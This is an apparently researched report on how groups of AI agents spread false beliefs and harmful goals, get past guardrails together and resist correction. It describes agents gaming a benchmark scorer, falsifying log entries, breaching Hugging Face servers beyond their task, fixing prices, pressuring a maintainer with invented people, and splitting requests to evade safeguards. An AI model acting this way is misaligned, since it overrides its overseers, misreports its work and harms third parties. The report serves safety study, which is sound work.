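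In both tests, one agent says something that the others don't support. Suppose the payment agent receives 40 such warnings about suppliers in a year, 20 true and 20 false, and can't tell them apart. If it acts on a share *a* of them, it acts on 20*a* false warnings and ignores 20(1 − *a*) true ones. That makes 20 mistakes whatever *a* is, so a more sceptical agent would act on fewer false warnings but ignore more true ones, with the same total.

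The results of Weng and colleagues show the same pattern in real models. They measured how often a model adopted the group's right answer after getting the question wrong alone, and how often it gave up its own right answer for the group's wrong one:

| Model | Adopts a right answer | Gives up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% |
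| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0% | 9.2% |

Qwen2-7B followed the group and Llama3.1-70B ignored it, almost regardless of what the group said. The two models that fell between these extremes were better at judging when to follow the group. A tester who measured only how often a model gives up right answers would choose Llama3.1-70B and miss that it also rejects most corrections.

An agent can reduce both kinds of mistake only by using further information, such as a source's record or whether anyone else could have known the fact. Mythos 5 had the best result in both of Anthropic's tests, so the trade-off isn't fixed, and better models may handle it better. But Anthropic doesn't expect more intelligence to be enough. It points out that people don't rely on individual judgement alone. They also rely on reputation, which discourages lying, and on courts, which discount testimony from interested parties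 but still hear a lone witness. Agents mostly have no reputation to lose, and an agent may not remember how reliable another agent was last time.

### How a false claim comes to look established

Claims can outlast the conversation in which an agent made them. In the AI Village, a long-running project by the research group AI Digest, agents from several developers work towards shared goals using a group chat, email and documents. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that after 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and that it summarises the file when it gets too long. Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the word "unverified", the word has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries. Once the word is lost, the agent starts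 its next session with the claim recorded as fact.

In one incident, the agents invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents interpreted the correction as an attempt to make them doubt reality. They treated the logs of their own searches and discussions as evidence that the document existed. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village, in which it described the episode as the moment when the agents chose to trust their shared experience over the authorities.

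A false claim can also grow as agents repeat it. The agents built a website for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined, probably with an automated reply. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and noted that future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Each message exaggerated an earlier one, and no agent went back to the original reply.

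A confident denial can also lead agents to doubt a true statement. During a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the public chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced timestamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, the one that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information, and by the end of the day the denial had prevailed despite the logs.

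Kozobarich observed the Village as a field site, so these incidents show what can happen but not how often. They also don't show that agents do worse than people, who believe false rumours too. But they suggest that agents don't always accept a human correction when their own records contradict it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) notes that in the Hugging Face attack, too, later agents accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how their task was scored.

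The French-language site Techno-Science reports on a 16-day simulation in which researchers created eight worlds with ten agents each. They planted malicious instructions and false information, and gave agents access to other agents' private memories. None of the worlds withstood all three traps. Some agents recognised malicious content and warned their neighbours about it, but continued to interact with it themselves. In every world that received false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking. In one case, agents had stored a malicious web address in memory and still visited it about 46 hours later, so a check right after the attack could have missed the later visit.

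*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) appears to cover the same simulation, which it attributes to Emergence, but it counts seven worlds instead of eight. The researchers designed the environment to expose weaknesses, and there were too few worlds to show how common those weaknesses are.

Deleting an agent's memory doesn't necessarily stop a harmful goal from spreading to later agents. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studied how such a goal spreads when an agent writes notes that later agents inherit. The goal could survive 100 unrelated sessions and carry over to more capable, better aligned successors. Propagation fell from 71 to 34 per cent when another model audited the memory. With the memory removed altogether, it was still 11 per cent, because agents also left the goal in ordinary files. When the starting agent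 had only harmful values, with no explicit goal and no instruction to spread them, propagation still occurred in 18 per cent of runs.

### When does a behaviour spread through a population?

Suppose each agent that adopts a behaviour leads R others to adopt it, on average. If R is 0.8, one initial case leads to 0.8 further cases, which lead to 0.64, then 0.51 and so on. The behaviour dies out after a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last until too few agents remain that could still adopt the behaviour.

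R is the number of agents each agent meets, multiplied by the chance of persuading each of them. A behaviour that fades in a small trial could therefore spread once the same agents have more contacts, as with errors that spread between linked agents.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread, using "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. In one experiment, pairs of agents exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, keeping only their files. Agents that had adopted the idea then met new agents, for up to ten rounds. The researchers used an automated search to find texts that spread well.

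How often an agent passed the idea on depended on where it had stored it. If the idea was in the file that the software loads into the agent's instructions at the start of each session, the agent passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. If it was in another file, the rate was 17 per cent, mostly because the agent never brought the idea up. Since 88 per cent of the affected agents were in the first group, the average rate was about 50 per cent, so the number of affected agents would tend to grow once each met more than two others.

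Even when each affected agent persuades more than one other on average, an idea can die out by chance. If each affected agent meets three others and has a 50 per cent chance of persuading each one, that average (R) is 1.5, but an idea that starts with one agent still dies out about 24 per cent of the time. A single test run in which nothing spreads is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Susceptibility varied between models, and greater capability didn't always protect them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in this experiment and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Content also mattered. In a separate test with a team of six coding agents, a harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more easily than the belief that AI should dominate humans. GPT-5.4 and both Claude models rejected the harmful belief, but it spread among Gemini 3 Flash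 agents. Those agents often altered files to keep it going, but tried to contact the underlying cloud system in only 1 of 20 trials.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited, mainly because it was easy to prevent. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for new texts to overcome the warning. Warned agents often persuaded affected ones to delete the idea. If the warning works perfectly and agents meet at random, warning just over a third of them is enough to bring R from 1.5 to below 1.

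Agents with a task also passed ideas on less often, because the work distracted them. On a simulated social network, agents were more distrustful and unrelated posts diluted the message. No idea spread there by persuasion alone. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas but no evidence that any was very successful.

These results could be too reassuring, because a text that overcomes the warning may exist even though the search didn't find one. Anderson suggests the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would arise and spread naturally. The warning also works only if the agent can recognise what it is reading.

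Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied subliminal prompting, which agents would find harder to recognise. It uses text seemingly unrelated to a subject to make a model favour that subject. *Thought Virus* reports that one agent biased this way spread the bias through a whole network of six agents, in two layouts. The bias weakened as it spread but remained measurable throughout. A filter that looks for suspicious content would have little to detect, so Anderson considers this threat much harder to monitor. But a bias that weakens at every step is less likely to take over a large population than an idea that agents copy in full.

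The layout of the network affects how far an idea spreads. In the coding team, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that it spread much less when the first agent could reach the others only through a single intermediary. But limiting agents to a few neighbours doesn't always help. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a 1993 proof by the economist Glenn Ellison that an inferior strategy can take over a network of local contacts very quickly if it is the less risky choice for someone who doesn't know what their neighbours will do.

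Microsoft's tests give another reason not to generalise from single agents. In its simulated marketplace, attacks hidden in messages worked on smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The company then extended its tests to groups of interacting agents. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) reports that even advanced models such as GPT-5 struggled there, and that single malicious messages spread from agent to agent. Because the two examples involve different models as well as different settings, they don't show how much of the difference came from the network. Measuring that would require giving the same model the same message, once alone and once among other agents.

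## Can a group of agents get past guardrails that each member respects?

In joint circumvention, a group of agents brings about what guardrails forbid, although no member breaks its own guardrail when judged alone, meaning only by its instructions, the messages it received and the actions it took. This differs from an agent skipping a required check because its peers do. That agent has broken a rule, and the violation appears in its log.

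### Five orders of $9,000

Suppose a company lets each of five agents spend up to $10,000 without a human's approval, and each orders $9,000 of desks from the same supplier. Every order is within the limit, but nobody has approved the $45,000 total, as when the purchasing team split the cost of a machine. The guardrail checks each agent's spending separately, while the company wanted approval whenever the agents' combined spending exceeded $10,000.

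Small changes to the example show the limits of the definition. If one agent orders $11,000 worth of desks, it breaks its own limit, which is an ordinary failure. If a single agent places all five orders, the rule has the same gap, but a single-agent test could find it. If the agents buy five unrelated things for five departments, they still spend $45,000, but whether they have circumvented anything depends on whether the company wanted to control each purchase, payments to each supplier, or total spending. A tester has to specify this in writing before the test.

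The definition doesn't require intent. The agents may have split the order to avoid the approval, or five office managers may each have asked a different agent for desks. Either way, the payments are the same and the rule has the same gap.

The company could cut each agent's limit to $2,000 to guarantee that the five together stay within $10,000, but then a single order for $3,000 would need approval. A shared running total is better, because it allows the first order and blocks the second, which would bring the total to $18,000. The software must reserve the money for each order before the next agent checks the total. Otherwise, five agents checking at the same moment would all find that nothing has been spent. Reid and colleagues similarly advise that a company whose agents deal with strangers should restrict what those agents can do collectively.

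### What each guardrail leaves out

Joint circumvention takes several forms. In each of them, a guardrail that covers one agent lacks a particular piece of information:

| Form | What the guardrail checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Divided task | Whether one agent's part is harmful | What the parts are for |
| Confused deputy | Whether the agent that acts has permission | Whether the agent that asked was entitled to the result |
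| Collusion | Whether one seller follows its own instructions | What prices would be under competition |
| Group capability | What one agent can do | What agents can do with each other's findings and resources |

A company might let its agents disclose average salaries but not individual ones. One agent reports that the five members of a team earn $60,000 on average, and another reports that the four members other than the manager earn $52,000 on average. Both answers follow the rule, but together they reveal that the manager earns 5 × $60,000 − 4 × $52,000 = $92,000, which neither agent could have known from its own question.

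Researchers have found the same weakness in safeguards against serious harm. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that an adversary can extract knowledge from a combination of individually safe models by dividing a task among them (cited in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Srivastav and Zhang found in 2025 that attacks succeed more often when the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Makins and colleagues found that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against such attacks, a result Anderson cites in discussing the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

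In the confused deputy problem, an agent that lacks permission for an action asks a second agent that has permission to take it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Suppose the search agent in a purchasing team isn't allowed to make payments. It asks the payment agent to pay a supplier's deposit. The payment agent is allowed to make payments, so it pays, and nothing checks whether the search agent was entitled to cause the payment. Reid and colleagues note that the problem isn't specific to AI, but they consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

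They recommend that each agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and that software check authorisation again at every sensitive action. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal the company no longer permits.

### Collusion with and without a private channel

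Anthropic tested collusion with a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, known as Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price falls to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

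Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging a message if they expect to compete again. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 for a product, and customers buy 90 units a round as long as the price is at most $14. If all three charge $14, each sells 30 units and earns $120 a round. A seller that drops its price to $13.99 sells all 90 and earns about $359, but if the others then cut their prices to $10, it earns nothing in later rounds. So undercutting pays only if fewer than two rounds remain after the current one. With n sellers, the threshold is n − 1 rounds, so undercutting is more tempting in a larger group. A seller can work this out using only the public prices.

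However, matching prices don't prove collusion, because competition also drives sellers to the same price, which is their cost. Prices that stay well above cost would be evidence of collusion, but Anthropic gives no figures for this or for how many games ended in collusion. The agreed minimum prices are stronger evidence than matching prices, since competing agents have no reason to set them.

A guardrail that looks for agreements in messages would catch the agents with a private channel but miss the ones that read the listings. Reid and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which agents signal covertly through word choice or the timing of their bids. They cite an experiment by Buscemi and colleagues in which GPT-4o agents developed the kind of signalling this would require. They warn developers against training agents to avoid detection by a message monitor, because that would reward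 less visible forms of collusion.

Training affects how readily agents collude. Anderson recounts that Claude began to form illegal cartels, lie and threaten rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

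### Do organisations of agents behave worse than one agent?

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that for some models, a group of agents that review each other's work was worse at catching ethical problems than a single agent. They gave the same task to a single agent and to an "AI organisation", their term for a group of agents with different roles and a common goal. Both ran on the same model.

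Ten of the twelve tasks asked a consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. One asked how a regional bank could grow its market presence and profits, a problem that the lender Countrywide Financial had tackled through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement. In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a working program:

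- One program recommended news articles and had to attract as many views as possible, but false articles attracted more views.
- The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

A language model graded the proposals twice, once for business value and once for how well they followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The researchers scored the software by running it. To test whether assigning roles was enough to change the behaviour, they also gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate a discussion between them.

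With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Their proposals scored an average of 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters, who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organisations, also rated the organisations as less ethical, with an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. The grading model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it overstated the gap somewhat.

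The records suggest two reasons. First, agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, while a single agent handled the whole problem. Second, in the news task, 37 of the 50 teams relied on a language model alone, while 30 of the 50 single agents combined one with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines.

Second, agents ignored objections or failed to raise them. When consultancy agents raised ethical concerns, the others did not reply and stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues found that adding review alone did not close the gap.

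The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. The organisations' business advantage also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy tasks, so much of it may have come from proposals a single agent would have avoided. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

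Shen and colleagues found similarly large gaps with Claude Sonnet 4, but no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations did not work well enough to be more effective than single agents. The study therefore shows that a single agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to an organisation's, but not that organisations are generally less ethical.

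Only some of this is joint circumvention in the strict sense. In the consultancy, one agent wrote the final proposal, so a reviewer who read that agent's output could have found the problem. The agents who supplied narrow pieces of analysis are closer to the strict sense, because each piece could be acceptable even though the proposal was not.

### Can agents that accept correction form a group that doesn't?

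An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction from humans, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group can fail to be corrigible even when each agent in it is. It extends the model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017).

In the original game, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Acting has a value u, which the human knows but the agent doesn't, and switching off has a value of 0. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that u is 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −10. Acting is then worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because a human who never makes mistakes will allow the action only when u is 10. An agent that is uncertain about what the human wants therefore has a reason to wait.

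Humans do make mistakes, so the model assumes that the human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)). The larger β is, the more error-prone the human. If the agent's uncertainty about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Agrawal and colleagues show that it prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The agent waits if it is unsure enough about the action and the human is reliable enough. Otherwise it is better off deciding for itself.

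Now suppose there are two agents, each with its own action. The actions are worth u₁ and u₂ alone, and f(u₁, u₂) together. Each agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other is switched off. Agrawal and colleagues judge the group by its Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium includes an agent that would rather not wait.

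The proof depends on what agent 1 adds when agent 2 acts without asking. Agent 1 can act as well, for a value of f(u₁, u₂), or switch off and leave a value of u₂. If it waits, the human chooses between these two outcomes. Subtracting u₂ from every value doesn't change which choice is best, so agent 1 faces the original game again, with u₁ replaced by

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

If the values add up, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, then z equals u₁ and the other agent makes no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group, however many there are. If the values don't add up, z can differ from u₁, and an agent that waits when alone may act when another agent is present.

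In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, both with a variance of 1, and β is 1. Alone, each agent waits, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. But if agent 2 launches its campaign, agent 1's gain from launching is z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit falls to 0.16, so agent 1 launches too. If agent 1 launches, the same calculation for agent 2 gives a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36, so agent 2 also launches.

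The only equilibrium is for both agents to launch their campaigns without approval. By their own estimates, this is worth −0.10 to agent 1 and 0.10 to agent 2, whereas both waiting would be worth about 0.4 to each. Agent 1 doesn't wait because the human might then run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems detect a cyber threat:

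| | Second system acts | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| First system waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

Each cell gives the first system's value, then the second's. Each system does best by matching the other's choice, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. With these values, a system should wait if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that the other will wait. Reliable information about the other system could be enough to secure the better outcome.

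The theorem proves that such failures are possible but doesn't establish how common they are. Even a small departure from simple addition can cause one. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 no longer waits when the other acts, because the expected value rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the problem with many other ways of combining values and regard it as the norm.

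But the main model makes strong assumptions: there is one human, and the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. In the advertising example, each agent knows that the other disagrees about both campaigns, yet doesn't reconsider its own estimate. The failure also depends on human error. If the human always chose the best available option, waiting could never make the result worse, because it only gives the human more options.

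Other work also questions the assumptions of the single-agent model. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an agent with information the human lacks may sometimes avoid being switched off, even when it is assisting a perfectly rational human. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about games that are repeated or in which getting human feedback carries a penalty. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) instead works out what an agent facing an adversary would have to believe to remain corrigible.

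Language-model agents don't necessarily calculate expected values as the agents in these models do. The result still matters for testing because it shows that agents that defer to humans when alone are not guaranteed to do so together. Unlike the agents that ordered desks, each advertising agent overrides the human, so the violation would appear in its log once the system was running, though not in a test of that agent alone beforehand.

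### Do groups gain capability?

Developers often decide how to restrict a model by testing what it can do. Those tests could underestimate the danger if a group of agents can do more than its members can separately. Anthropic measured this by having agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 agents identical instructions, a computer each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

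| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Text processed (tokens) | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 coordinated agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Separate agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The group found nearly 13 times as many flaws, but it also processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. Roughly half the flaws it found were outside the core code that Anthropic had assigned the separate agents to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods needed comparable amounts of text per flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show that coordination made the agents better at finding flaws in the same code.

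The comparison does suggest that coordination changed which flaws the agents found. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite its much larger budget. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The model also mattered, as a coordinated group running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

A guardrail that limits each agent separately can fail to limit the group's total activity. The 45 agents together processed 27 million tokens, an average of about 600,000 each, so a limit of a million tokens per agent would not have restricted a typical member.

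Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack than in this search. A single agent can find a flaw in one piece of code by looking there, but an attack may require combining several flaws, and one agent can tell another what to look for. A group can also do more before the defenders respond. Anthropic likewise predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will eventually outperform separate ones. Both are predictions rather than measured results. Coordination can also fail when agents depend on each other's work, as it did when Anthropic's groups tried to build a game.

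### Misuse, permissions or the agents themselves?

Someone could object that none of this is about AI agents. Employees have long split orders to stay below approval limits, human sellers fix prices, and the confused deputy is an old problem in computer security. An attacker who divides up a harmful task is responsible for it, and a company that sets a limit per agent instead of per purchase has written a bad rule.

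The objection is right about the five orders. Any agents that obeyed the limit could have produced the same result, and a shared running total fixes the problem without any change to the agents. Proper authorisation checks would also prevent most confused deputy failures. Companies already know how to solve these problems, and calling them a new kind of AI behaviour would distract from that.

Failures on divided tasks are harder to dismiss as misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests because some people will make them, so a safeguard that an attacker can get past by dividing the request has failed at its purpose, even though the attacker is responsible for the misuse.

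The objection that permissions or misuse explain these failures is weakest where agents produce the result without anyone asking for it. Anthropic's sellers were told to maximise profit, not to fix prices. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap in two settings, although the tasks stayed the same. If the objection were the whole explanation, changing the model should have made little difference. It is also hard to write a rule such as "don't propose discriminatory lending" into a permission system, because following it requires judgement about the whole proposal.

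Permissions also work only if someone has authority over all the agents. A company can keep a running total for its own five agents, but competing sellers belong to different companies, and each company profits when prices stay high, so none has much reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the marketplace has to impose controls on collusion and monitor prices across all its sellers.

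## What did the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

Three incidents provide unplanned evidence. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, agents in a British government test targeted real software developers, and a hacking group divided an espionage campaign among agents. Anderson concludes that misbehaviour correlates across instances of a model and that being in a group can make it worse. The incidents partly support him, but none had a control group, so it is hard to separate the agents' influence on each other from what each would have done anyway.

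### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all fetched software from the same internal service. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used it to leave a message asking for help. Other agents soon found the message and replied.

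Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board by 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

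The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject such an answer. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and some looked for clues at Hugging Face, which hosts datasets for AI developers.

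The investigators understand that OpenAI used no scorer of that kind, so any of these agents could have submitted its answer and received full marks. The error compounded when the agent that started the board passed the mistaken belief on to a better-resourced successor, which then assigned work on the supposed problem to many others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this successor.

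According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The two reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave during the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could have several:

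| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This investigation supports Anderson's recommendation that a monitor should come from a different model family than the agents it watches.

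The reports also seem to conflict over the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, which were apparently tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both can be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read.

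### How far the test conditions limit the conclusions

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests and with other safeguards reduced. The systems that review agents' actions in OpenAI's products were also absent, but its general security monitoring was running and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Anderson's claim that OpenAI had disabled its monitoring is therefore only partly true.

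After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its products. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but the result is still a good reason not to apply the July numbers to agents in ordinary use.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot. Both descriptions can be right, because each condition is easy to imagine in a company that gives agents long tasks, even if all three rarely occur together.

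### Did the agents make each other worse?

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. These agents were not a random sample, so the figure does not show an extreme correlation across all instances. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6 per cent of them ever used the board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

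Many agents misbehaved at once partly because they were stuck for the same reason, much as independently written programs fail together on hard inputs. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

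But shared difficulty can't explain the timing. Participation climbed from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within a day of one agent confirming that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents with different tasks dropped other projects to join. The messages must have influenced the agents, either by showing them that an attack was possible or by making it seem acceptable.

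There is strong evidence that the group increased what agents could do. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected data with a credential it had taken from the board. Agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to collect information for the others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe how it is scored, but agents still running can. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

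There is less evidence that the group made agents more willing to break rules. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one continued because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. This resembles the experiments in which an agent opened a forbidden folder after its teammates had done so. But Anderson notes that the peers may only have given the agent an excuse to do what it was already inclined to do.

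The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. But no agent told a human. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered doing so, and some agents took their concerns to the board instead.

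Measuring how much the group mattered would require giving the same model the same impossible tasks with and without the board. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI's follow-up test changed the model's instructions and software but did not vary whether other agents were present.

The incident also provides little evidence about models from different developers, since both models were OpenAI's. Even those two may have behaved differently. The search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 running on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5 per cent of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, about 29 per cent of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 62 per cent of those on the internal model. These rough figures suggest that being on the board did not affect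 both models equally, though the two groups may have differed in their tasks, how long they could run or when they found the board.

### Would a single-agent test have predicted it?

The first step involved only one agent. On 8 May, during training, the agent couldn't reach some files that its task required, so it tried to break into the shared software service to get internet access. A single-agent test could have revealed this behaviour if the tester had given the agent an impossible task and access to such a service.

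Such a test could not have shown that hundreds of agents would divide up work, adopt each other's discoveries and take risks for the group. But OpenAI did not need a new kind of test to discover that its agents were communicating. Agents began leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed late that month. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked unusual network activity to agents using an improvised message board during ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

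OpenAI paused some evaluations after an outage in early July, replaced the compromised service and resumed on 7 July. A new board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led it to respond earlier, and says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the messages mattered. A multi-agent test would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the agents had acted on its results.

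### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with one agent working on a challenge in each run. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the test's scope on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions:

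| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real harm, and no agent broke out of its test environment.

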